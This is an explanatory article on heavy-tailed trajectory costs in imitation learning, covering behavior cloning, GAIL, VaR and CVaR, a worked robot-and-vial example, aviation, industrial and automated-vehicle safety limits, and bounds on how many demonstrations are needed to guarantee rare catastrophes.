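# Heavy-tailed trajectory costs in imitation learning

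## What trajectory cost is and how its tail is described

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying an expert, a person or program that already does it. An engineer records the expert's actions, such as a driver's steering, a surgeon's hand movements or another program's motor commands, and trains a neural network to act the same way. The resulting rule for choosing an action from what the system observes is called a policy. Engineers mostly judge a policy by comparing its average score over many attempts with the expert's. But that average can be good even when a handful of attempts went disastrously wrong. Researchers who study heavy-tailed trajectory costs ask whether a learned policy has such attempts more often than its expert, and how anyone would find out.

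The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step t the system is in a state s, the policy draws an action a with probability π(a|s), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A cost function c(s, a) puts a price on the step. Many benchmarks hand out rewards instead, and a reward counts as a negative cost, so costs can lie below zero and lower is always better. One complete episode from start to finish is a run, or trajectory. Its trajectory cost is the total:

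Z = c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + … up to the last step

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later costs. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) includes it in its definition of trajectory cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward or cost signal), adds up the step costs without discounting. The plain sum seems better for accidents, because with γ = 0.99 a breakage that costs 10,000 at step 500 adds only about 66 to the discounted total.

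The trajectory cost Z varies from run to run even when the policy is fixed, because the starting state differs, the world may respond differently to the same action, and many policies choose actions partly at random. Each policy therefore has a distribution of trajectory costs, and the tail is its high-cost end. A run is catastrophic if its cost exceeds a limit the evaluator set in advance. Training the policy doesn't require a cost function, but the evaluator needs one to compare the policy with the expert. In a simulator, the built-in reward usually fills this role. On a real robot, someone has to specify the cost of outcomes such as a broken object.

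### Two ways to copy an expert

Behavior cloning, the simplest method, treats the demonstrations as a supervised-learning dataset and trains a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. For policies that output probabilities, the standard loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions (the survey *Physical AI*, 2026). Training minimizes the average of this loss over the demonstrations (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The loss contains no term for the cost of a run. It also covers only the situations the expert encountered, whereas a policy in operation changes what it observes next with each action. For that reason, *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

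Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) compares where the two policies go as well as what they do there. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built it on the occupancy measure, which records how often, on average over runs, a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ γᵗ · P(state at step t is s), summed over all steps t

A policy's average trajectory cost is the sum of each state-action pair's cost weighted by its entry in the policy's occupancy measure ρ, or E[Z] = Σ ρ(s, a)·c(s, a). A policy with the expert's occupancy measure therefore has the expert's average cost under any cost function of this form, so the learner doesn't need to know the expert's cost function. GAIL tries to match the two occupancy measures by training two networks in alternation. A classifier learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs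 from the expert's, and the policy then changes to make the classifier less accurate. In the ideal case, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the result, this minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the two occupancy measures, less a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. The expert isn't needed after the demonstrations, but the policy has to act during training, in a simulator or in the world, to produce its own state-action pairs.

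### The claim

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) trained GAIL policies on simulated robots and examined the full distribution of trajectory costs under the expert's cost function. They reported that on several tasks the learned policies had a heavier high-cost tail than the expert, so they produced high-cost trajectories more often. They concluded that the reliability of such policies was questionable for applications like robotic surgery and autonomous driving, and repeated the claim in a two-page conference version of *RAIL* (2018).

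The claim is that, for some limit L that matters, P(Z > L) is larger for the learned policy than for its expert. The 2017 experiments support a narrower claim than the one people tend to repeat, because they covered only GAIL on a few simulated bodies and included no behavior-cloning policy. Imitation in general may plausibly produce catastrophic runs more often than the expert does, but that needs its own evidence. The original finding is also in dispute, since Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not see tails as poor as those in the 2017 paper.

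### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Two statistics, both from finance, turn talk about tails into numbers. Each needs a worst share q, the fraction of the costliest runs under study, so that q = 0.1 means the worst tenth. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at which that share begins:

VaR(q) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − q

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share. If the costs spread out smoothly, so that no single value has a noticeable probability of its own, this is just the average of all costs at or above VaR. The general formula looks less friendly:

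CVaR(q) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺]/q, where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced this form, in which ν can be read as a trial cut-off. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(Z > ν)/q. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share q of the runs cost more than ν, and stops falling once that share has come down to q, where ν equals VaR. A single minimization thus gives both CVaR, which is the minimum, and VaR, which is a value of ν that attains it. With N recorded runs, the sample average replaces the expectation, and when q·N is a whole number the minimum is the mean cost of the q·N highest-cost runs. For the worst tenth of fifty runs, it is the mean of the five highest costs.

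Many papers write α instead of q, some for the share of worst runs and others for the share left out. Santara and colleagues set α = 0.9 as a confidence level, meaning that they look at the worst tenth. Lacotte and colleagues also call α a confidence level, but their α = 0.3 means the worst 30%. Newer imitation-learning papers differ too. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) puts the confidence level in the subscript as 1 − δ, where δ is a small risk parameter, while *SafeMIL* (2025) uses the worst share and reports CVaR at 50, 30, 20 and 10 percent. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* also uses the worst share, averaging the largest fraction α of the costs. In their 1999 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev use β for the confidence level and α for the cut-off cost. The quickest way to tell what α means is to check the divisor in the minimization formula, since a divisor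 of 1 − α means that α is a confidence level and q = 1 − α, while a divisor of α means that q = α.

### A robot with a glass vial

An invented example shows how these statistics can conflict. A robot carries a glass vial across a laboratory. An ordinary trip has a cost of about 10, a broken vial has a cost of 10,000, and any run with a cost above 1,000 counts as catastrophic. The expert breaks one vial in 10,000 runs. The clone, a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations, is a little quicker on ordinary trips but breaks ten vials in 10,000 runs.

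| | Expert | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs, per 10,000 | 9,999 at cost 10 | 9,990 at cost 9 |
| Catastrophic runs, per 10,000 | 1 at cost 10,000 | 10 at cost 10,000 |
| Average cost | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| VaR, worst tenth (q = 0.1) | 10 | 9 |
| CVaR, worst tenth (q = 0.1) | 20.0 | 108.9 |
| CVaR, q = 0.01 | 109.9 | 1,008.1 |
| CVaR, q = 0.001 | 1,009 | 10,000 |
| CVaR, q = 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

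The clone has a lower VaR than the other policy for the worst tenth of trips, 9 against 10. The worst tenth begins among the ordinary trips for both policies, so VaR is the cost of an ordinary trip and would be the same if a broken vial cost a million. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, count it among VaR's serious faults that it doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond the threshold are. They also criticize its instability when probability is concentrated at particular costs. The clone's VaR, for example, jumps from 9 at q = 0.001 to 10,000 at q = 0.0009.

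CVaR for the worst tenth averages the 1,000 highest-cost runs out of 10,000. For the expert, these are one run with a broken vial and 999 ordinary trips, so the CVaR is (10,000 + 999 × 10)/1,000 = 19.99. For the clone, they are ten runs with broken vials and 990 ordinary trips, so it is (100,000 + 990 × 9)/1,000 = 108.91. The minimization formula gives the same value for the clone. With ν = 9, the average excess is 0.001 × 9,991 = 9.991, and 9 + 9.991/0.1 = 108.91.

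The gap between the policies also depends on q. It is still about ninefold at one in a hundred but vanishes at one in 10,000, because the statistic then depends only on how bad a broken vial is and no longer on how often one occurs. Confusing the two meanings of α can also cause large errors. Someone who computes the clone's CVaR over the worst 90% of runs, thinking that 0.9 stands for the worst tenth, gets 20.1, which is almost exactly the expert's true figure for the worst tenth.

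The simple definition, the average of all costs at or above VaR, can fail when many runs have the same cost. In the vial example nearly all runs do, so the definition includes every run and gives the plain averages, 11.0 and 19.0. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR gives 10,000 for both policies. Neither result is the average over the worst tenth of runs. The 1999 paper avoided the problem by assuming smooth distributions, and in 2002 Rockafellar and Uryasev solved it by splitting the tied runs and counting just enough of them to make up the chosen share. Santara and colleagues write the simple definition and the minimization formula as if they were always equal, which is harmless when costs vary smoothly. For a task scored as success or failure, an evaluator should use the minimization formula, or sort the runs and average the worst ones.

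The expert has the lower average in the table, but whether an exact average reveals the clone's failures depends on the price of a vial. If a broken vial costs 1,120 instead of 10,000, both policies average 10.11 per run, and at any lower price the clone has the better average, even though it still breaks ten times as many vials. At 1,120, CVaR for the worst tenth is still higher for the clone (20.1, against 11.1 for the expert), but the size of that gap also depends on the price. The number of runs above the limit does not change with the price as long as the price stays above the limit, which is a good reason to report it beside CVaR.

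These figures assume that the evaluator knows the full distributions. Suppose instead that the evaluator records fifty runs of the clone. The chance that none of them is catastrophic is 0.999⁵⁰, about 95%. In that case every run costs 9, so the estimated mean, VaR and CVaR are all 9, and the clone appears to beat the expert on all three measures. CVaR is the right quantity here, but this estimate of it is worthless because the sample contains no catastrophic runs, and a better definition would not correct that estimation error.

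### Heavy tails, strict and loose

In probability theory, a trajectory cost Z has a heavy tail if P(Z > z) falls more slowly than any exponential as z grows, meaning that P(Z > z)e^(λz) is unbounded for every λ > 0. Power-law tails, such as one where P(Z > z) shrinks like 1/z², are heavy, while normal and exponential tails are not. Because the definition concerns arbitrarily large costs, no finite set of runs can show directly whether a distribution meets it.

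Under this definition, most policies in the imitation-learning literature cannot have heavy-tailed costs. If a run lasts at most T steps and each step costs at most m, the run costs at most T·m. The probability of a higher cost is zero, which is below every exponential. This applies to both vial policies, whose costs can never exceed 10,000.

But a bounded cost can look just like a heavy-tailed one over the range that an evaluator cares about. The clone's probability of exceeding a given cost is 0.001 for every cost from 9 to 9,999, then drops suddenly to zero. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) examines a related question, how much heavy-tailed behavior remains when a power law is capped, and finds that it depends jointly on the cap and the number of observations. When the sample hardly ever reaches the cap ("soft" truncation), the data behave much as if there were no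 cap. When the sample reaches it often ("hard" truncation), much of the heavy-tailed behavior disappears. The paper offers statistical tests for deciding between the two cases.

Santara and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" loosely. Their histograms zoom in on the region more than two standard deviations from the mean, and when they call a GAIL policy's costs "more heavy-tailed", they mean that it has more runs, or worse ones, in that region than the expert. They don't fit a tail exponent or test how fast the tail decays. The loose sense is reasonable for someone deciding whether to let the robot carry vials, because the strict sense has no bearing on whether the policy breaks one vial in 10,000 or ten in 10,000.

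Santara and colleagues write that a heavier tail, in this loose sense, means a higher CVaR, but CVaR can also rise because every run gets somewhat worse. Adding 5 to the cost of each run raises CVaR by 5 and leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. For normally distributed costs, CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so a policy that is a bit worse on average and a bit less consistent will have a higher CVaR without any unusually costly runs. In the 2017 paper, the GAIL policy's CVaR on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, was well above the expert's, but the policy's histogram showed no heavy tail.

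Subtracting each policy's mean cost from its CVaR removes the effect of a uniform shift in cost, but a wider spread still raises the result. In the vial example, the result is about 9 for the expert and about 90 for the clone. Nearly all of that difference arises because the clone breaks ten times as many vials.

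## Which tasks cannot tolerate rare failures

A failure rate alone can't settle whether a policy is acceptable, because the harm from each failure depends on the task. Ten broken vials in 10,000 trips matter little if the vials hold salt water, since a technician can mop the floor and fill another one. If they hold a live virus, the laboratory would probably refuse to run the clone and might also question whether the expert is safe enough.

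The price of a failure is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose an ordinary run costs c, a catastrophic run costs C, and a run is catastrophic with probability p. The expected cost is then

E[Z] = (1 − p)·c + p·C

Catastrophic runs account for more than half of the average cost once C/c exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is close to 1/p when p is small. For the clone, p is 0.001 and C/c is about 1,111, so one run in a thousand contributes 10.0 of the average cost of 19.0. If a broken vial cost a million, breakages would contribute 1,000 of the average of 1,009, and reducing the cost of every ordinary trip to zero would lower the average by less than 1%.

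An average accounts for the tail for someone who knows the exact distribution, agrees with the price and cares only about the total. But it also lets small savings offset large losses. At the break-even price of 1,120 per vial, the savings from the clone's quicker trips offset its nine extra breakages. That is a fair exchange for glassware, but few people would accept it if the nine breakages were nine injured technicians. An evaluator needs a separate limit on how often outcomes like injuries occur.

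### Repetition and scale

A chance of one in 10,000 sounds negligible for a single run, but hardly anyone trains a policy to run it once. If runs fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophic run in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

where np is the expected number of catastrophic runs. With p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, np is 1 and the chance is 63%. After 30,000 runs it is 95%. Keeping it down to 1% over 10,000 runs takes a p of about one in a million. The clone, which breaks a vial once in 1,000 trips, would get through 10,000 trips without a breakage only about once in 22,000 attempts.

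A fleet accumulates runs much faster than one robot. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, each robot does 100 runs a day, and one run in 100,000 is catastrophic. The fleet does 100,000 runs a day and averages one catastrophe a day. A technician who looks after a single robot would see one about every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years, and could honestly report that the robot works fine.

### What makes a rare failure unacceptable

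Parcel sorting tolerates failure well. If the gripper drops a box, the belt brings it round again, and the company loses perhaps ten seconds. If that happens with one parcel in 100, the average delay is a tenth of a second per parcel. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites one failure in 10,000 items as a threshold for deploying manipulation robots at scale. An arm that handles 10,000 parcels a day would then fail about once a day, which most warehouses could tolerate. Average throughput is a sensible measure for this job, and a policy with a heavier tail than its expert's may still be the better choice.

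In surgery, a retry often can't repair the damage. During a gallbladder removal, a surgeon can replace a loose clip, but a cut through the main bile duct may need major repair. For software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, the harm from a mistake depends as much on the setup as on the task. An agent that deletes a folder does little harm if last night's backup exists, but a lot if it also deletes the backup. A bank can often reverse a card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is normally final.

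The person who gets hurt may also never have agreed to the risk. A cyclist beside a driverless taxi, unlike its passenger, did not choose to use it and gains nothing from a cheaper ride. Averages are especially misleading here, because total injuries can fall while cyclists fare worse. Under the British government's draft rules, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

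A human supervisor offers only limited protection, even when there is time to react. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator of a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action about one time in ten when action is needed. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in 100 may be achievable. A supervisor therefore cuts the rate of catastrophic runs by a factor of ten to 100 at most, provided that a warning comes early enough. If a fruit-slicing robot's knife is ten centimetres from someone's hand and moving towards it at one metre per second, it will reach the hand in a tenth of a second, too soon for anyone to react. Some machines, such as a robot arm that handles parcels, can stop safely at any moment, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't.

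Recognizing a danger doesn't guarantee that the machine will ask for help either. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that plan a robot's actions on 23 simulated tasks, some of them hazardous. In a cutting task with a person nearby, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly identified the hazard to the person in all 100 episodes, but it never requested assistance, and every episode ended in an unsafe state. The model planned from instructions instead of copying an expert, and it failed every time rather than rarely, so the result isn't evidence about heavy tails. It does show that engineers can't rely on a human backup if the machine has to call for it.

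Rare failures are also harder to tolerate when many robots run the same network, because they can all fail at once. If the 1,000 robots in the company's fleet fail independently, the company has about one accident a day and can learn from the first few. But suppose they all run the same network, and a supplier changes the labels on the vials in a way that the network misreads. The company might then have 1,000 accidents in one day after 1,000 days with none, even though the average is still about one a day.

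Shared weaknesses also undermine backup systems. Two independent controllers that each fail once in 100,000 runs fail together once in ten billion. If the controllers are instead copies of one network looking at the same image, they fail together once in 100,000, so the second copy adds no protection. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on judging the safety of aircraft systems, warns that low failure probabilities often rest on an assumption of independence that may not hold in practice. It recommends specific studies to check that assumption, including a search for specification, design or maintenance errors that could affect several systems at once.

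Some losses also have no practical ceiling. Dropping a parcel can destroy no more than its contents, but lighting a candle next to loose flour, another robot task used by Zhang and colleagues, might burn a tablecloth or a building. Simulated benchmarks don't show this difference because they cap the loss from each run. When nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be, any average that includes it, such as CVaR, depends on a guess, so it makes more sense to limit the probability of that outcome. An engineer can sometimes restore a ceiling, for example by letting a software agent spend only £100 a day instead of giving it access to everything in the company's main account.

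Few tasks have all of these features. In robotic surgery, the patient has usually consented, a surgeon is at the table, and one operation harms at most one patient, so the main worries are permanent injury and a fault shared by many identical robots. Driving can permanently injure people, including bystanders, with very little warning, and large fleets run the same software. A software agent may injure nobody, but it can delete a database before anyone reads the log, and thousands of copies may be running at the time.

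### Limits in official safety practice

Several older industries set numerical limits on the probability of failure long before learned policies existed. The FAA classifies each failure condition (a failure together with its effects on the airplane and the people in it) by severity, and allows a lower probability for more severe effects.

| Failure condition | Typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
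|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

A thousand airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate three million flight hours annually, so at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour the whole fleet would experience a given catastrophic condition about once in 330 years. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

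In addition to its numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It doesn't accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen. So a design in which one wrong output from a neural network could bring down an airplane would seem unacceptable, however rarely the network erred. The FAA also says its figures are not goals for accident rates.

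Factories and chemical plants use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. It grades a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high, by its safety integrity level (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the failure limits for functions that act only on occasional demand. The hourly limits, for functions in frequent or continuous use, combine figures from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs with the lowest failure rate that the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says anyone may claim, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

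| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To compare a policy with the last column, an evaluator multiplies the policy's failure rate per run by the number of runs per hour. At six runs an hour, the vial expert's one breakage in 10,000 runs becomes 6 × 10⁻⁴ breakages per hour, 60 times the upper edge of SIL 1. The comparison only makes sense if a broken vial endangers someone, since the levels apply to functions that protect people or plant. If nobody has treated a control system as safety-related, HSE does not allow its claimed failure rate to be lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour.

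Engineers usually calculate the hardware side of these figures from the failure rates of individual parts. In a worked example, The 61508 Association calculates that a system that shuts valves when the pressure rises reduces risk by a factor of 777. The factor drops to 295 for the same valves and sensors with a larger allowance for parts that fail together and realistic assumptions about what routine tests miss. A neural network has no parts list to support even this kind of estimate, so evaluators have to rely largely on recorded runs, and checking the strictest limits requires far more runs than most laboratories have.

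The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the first part of the third edition, lists voting as closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. The new text clarifies how artificial intelligence falls within its scope but limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis. It therefore seems unlikely to include a method for showing that a learned policy meets a particular safety integrity level.

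Automated driving has no official number of this kind. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to the law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the system can't rely on real-time learning that modifies it on the road. A policy trained on demonstrations and then frozen would seem to remain eligible.

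Regulation No. 185 is not yet law. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice giving participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, around the end of January 2027. Countries outside that process may need a further step. Bennett Jones notes that Canada must put the framework into domestic regulation before it binds anyone there.

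Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the same standard, calling for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The detailed principles are still a draft. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ends on 9 September 2026 and the final statement is expected to go to Parliament in 2027. In the draft, the government treats a careful and competent driver as better than average, because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. Under the draft, any human data used for comparison should come mainly from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

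The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early deployments to be too small for statistically significant conclusions. Collision rates also differ between types of road, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is in use. *Automated vehicles* instead sets out ten principles, many of them about observable behaviour such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers.

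That step is open to doubt for anyone concerned with rare failures, because a car could drive perfectly throughout its tests and still, once in a million miles, make a mistake that no careful driver would make. Two manufacturers could also claim to meet the same careful-driver standard after measuring different things. A British proposal for guidance on the UN regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines the careful driver's level, and would accept either a model of a reference driver or a set of behaviours.

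He and colleagues would also prefer a numerical limit here. Alongside the limits for aircraft and manipulation robots, they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per population for automated cars, which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. They propose that developers prove a system's failure rate is below a preset limit and then keep lowering that limit. The figures they cite use different units (flight hours, items handled and population), so ranking them requires converting them first.

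### The expert's rate or a fixed limit

These rules contain two different criteria for a learned policy. With L as the limit for a catastrophic run, they are:

No worse than the expert: P(Z > L) for the policy ≤ P(Z > L) for the expert

Absolute limit: P(Z > L) for the policy ≤ p*, a number that someone fixed in advance

The vial example shows how they can disagree. The table also includes a perfect copy of the expert, which breaks vials just as often. The looser limit might be suitable if the vials hold salt water, and the stricter one if they hold a virus.

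| | Breakages per 10,000 trips | No worse than the expert | Limit of 20 per 10,000 | Limit of 0.1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 10 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Perfect copy | 1 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The relative criterion is too strict for salt water, where it rejects a faster clone that does negligible harm, and too lenient for a virus, where it accepts a clone that is ten times too dangerous.

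The case for the relative criterion is that if the laboratory rejects the policy, the expert will keep carrying the vials and breaking some of them, so replacing the expert with an equally reliable policy adds no breakages. The criterion also avoids having to declare how many accidents are tolerable, which is awkward when the accidents injure people. It also allows for difficult conditions, because an icy road raises the human crash rate too.

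A strict absolute limit can do harm. Suppose the limit is one breakage per 100,000 trips, and the expert causes ten while a new policy causes five. Rejecting the new policy leaves the breakage rate twice as high as it could be. The British government similarly warns that holding automated vehicles to a standard above careful and competent driving would delay their safety benefits.

But the expert's own rare failures may be unacceptable. *Automated vehicles* reports that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, so faithfully copying human drivers would be a poor goal. Some respondents to an earlier British call for evidence considered even the standard of a careful and competent driver too low, given the technology's potential.

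Scale makes the objection stronger. A technician who carries 2,000 vials a year and breaks one in 10,000 will break one every five years on average, and the laboratory may never have considered whether that rate is acceptable. A fleet that makes 36.5 million trips a year at the same rate breaks 3,650 vials a year. If the fleet only replaced technicians' existing trips, the total number of broken vials would stay the same, but laboratories tend to make more trips when trips are cheap.

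The relative criterion also depends on who counts as the expert. A robot might learn from a laboratory's best technician, an average one, or whoever is available, and each choice sets a different standard. The UN and British rules use an idealized driver, which excludes drunk and distracted driving from the standard. But this standard is harder to measure, because ordinary crash records mix careful drivers with everyone else.

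For tasks that can injure people, it seems best to apply both the relative and the absolute criterion. The relative one tests whether the replacement makes each run more dangerous, and the absolute one tests whether the task is tolerable at the planned scale. If a policy passes the first and fails the second, the expert fails the second too, and the laboratory should ask whether anyone should carry a virus in a glass vial. Where a failure costs only money and the operator bears the loss, an absolute limit and an accurate average are probably enough. The British Act also requires both that the vehicles be as safe as a careful and competent driver and that they improve road safety overall.

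### Setting a limit for each run

Working out an absolute limit per run takes four steps. The figures are for one vial robot that makes 100 trips a day.

1. Name the catastrophic outcome precisely enough that two people would classify the same run in the same way. "A vial breaks outside the sealed cabinet" is usable, but "a serious accident" isn't.
2. Count the runs per year over all copies of the policy. One robot makes 36,500 trips a year, and a fleet of 1,000 makes 36.5 million.
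3. Choose the number of catastrophic runs per year that the people who bear the risk could tolerate. Suppose they settle on one.
4. Divide that number by the yearly runs. The limit is one in 36,500 per trip for the single robot and one in 36.5 million for the fleet.

At its rate of one in 10,000, the expert would break three or four vials a year on the single robot's schedule, and the clone would break 36 or 37, so neither meets the limit. The third step needs the most thought, because an average of one breakage a year still means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. A laboratory that wants a 95% chance of a year without breakages has to choose an average of about 0.05, which lowers the single robot's limit to roughly one in 700,000. If ten catastrophic outcomes share that allowance equally, as failure conditions do in aviation, each gets about one in seven million.

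## Why matching the expert on average does not match its worst runs

A limit of one catastrophic run in 36,500, let alone one in 36.5 million, is far smaller than the error engineers usually tolerate when they call a clone close to its expert. They usually compare average costs, so lower costs on ordinary trips can offset extra breakages. A clone with the vial expert's average cost of 11.0 could break as many as eleven vials in 10,000 trips if its ordinary trips cost nothing.

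Stricter measures of closeness compare the probabilities of whole runs. But most guarantees that theorists prove limit the difference between two probabilities, and for a rare event the ratio matters much more.

### Differences and ratios

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of runs. If it is at most ε, then for every cost limit L

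P(Z > L) for the clone ≤ P(Z > L) for the expert + ε

Suppose the expert has a catastrophic run once in a million and the total variation distance ε between the expert's runs and the clone's is 0.01. An observer who watched a single run and had to guess which policy produced it would be right at most 50.5% of the time. Yet the bound allows the clone a catastrophe probability of up to 0.010001, about ten thousand times the expert's. A clone that crashes in one run in a hundred and otherwise behaves exactly like the expert is still within ε of it, so total variation distance alone can't give a better bound.

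A bound on the ratio would be far more useful. Suppose no run is more than M times as likely under the clone as under the expert. Adding up the probabilities of all the catastrophic runs gives

P(Z > L) for the clone ≤ M · P(Z > L) for the expert

With M = 2, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the expert has at most a two-in-a-million chance under the clone. The same M also limits CVaR, since the clone's worst tenth of runs can cost no more on average than the expert's worst twentieth. Two probabilities can have a small difference but a large ratio. The two vial policies, for example, have breakage probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, which differ by only 0.0009, but one is ten times the other.

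M is not normally finite in behavior cloning. The world responds the same way to both policies, so the ratio for a run is the product, over its steps, of the clone's probability for the action divided by the expert's. If the clone has any chance of taking an action that the expert never takes in that state, the ratio is infinite.

Training does little to discourage disastrous actions when they are rare. For example, a clone might drive into a wall at the first step with probability 1% and otherwise copy the expert exactly. It would give every demonstrated run 99% of the probability that the expert does, so its negative log-likelihood per run would be higher by −log 0.99, or about 0.01. That difference would be hard to see in a training curve.

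### What a thousand demonstrations guarantee

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a guarantee for behavior cloning that lies somewhere between a difference and a ratio. It uses the squared Hellinger distance:

D² = Σ (√P(run under the clone) − √P(run under the expert))², summed over all possible runs

The distance is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never produce the same run. Their result is

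D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

where n is the number of demonstrations, each a complete run, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which allows for an unlucky set of demonstrations. It assumes that the set of candidate policies is finite and contains the expert, and that training finds the candidate with the lowest negative log-likelihood. The expert may choose its actions partly at random.

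A bound on catastrophes takes one more step. Sort all runs into catastrophic ones and the rest, and let p be the clone's probability of a catastrophic run and p_E the expert's. Lumping runs together can't increase the squared Hellinger distance, so

(√p − √p_E)² ≤ D²

If the expert never has a catastrophic run, p_E is 0 and

p ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

With about 4.85 million candidate policies and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, log(|Π|/δ) is 20 and the bound is 40/n. A thousand demonstrations therefore guarantee only that the clone has a catastrophic run at most 4% of the time, although the expert never has one. Lowering that limit to one run in a million takes 40 million demonstrations, which a technician who carries 2,000 vials a year would need 20,000 years to record.

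If the expert itself fails once in a million runs, the number of demonstrations depends on how large an increase the laboratory can accept:

| Guaranteed maximum for the clone | Increase over the expert | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 2-fold | 233 million |
| 10 in a million | 10-fold | 8.6 million |
| 100 in a million | 100-fold | 494,000 |
| 10,000 in a million | 10,000-fold | 4,100 |

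These numbers would be even worse without the Hellinger distance. The total variation distance is at most D, the square root of D², so using it instead would give 20% rather than 4% for a thousand demonstrations, and reaching one in a million would take 40 trillion demonstrations.

The 4% is a guaranteed upper limit on how often a clone trained on a thousand demonstrations has a catastrophic run. The theorem doesn't estimate the true rate, which may be zero, so an engineer who wants to know it has to measure it.

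A tighter analysis could shrink the constants but not the basic dependence on n, because Foster and colleagues proved that no learning method can beat a rate of 1/n in general, even if it can query the expert during training. The hard cases in their proof have only two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

Suppose a warning light comes on in one trip in a thousand, and the expert always responds correctly. There is a 37% chance that the light never comes on in a thousand demonstrations. In that case the learner has to guess the right response, and if it guesses wrong, it will have a catastrophe in one trip in a thousand. That is forty times better than the guaranteed 4%, but a thousand times worse than one in a million. An engineer who already knows the right response can program it in, but that adds an assumption.

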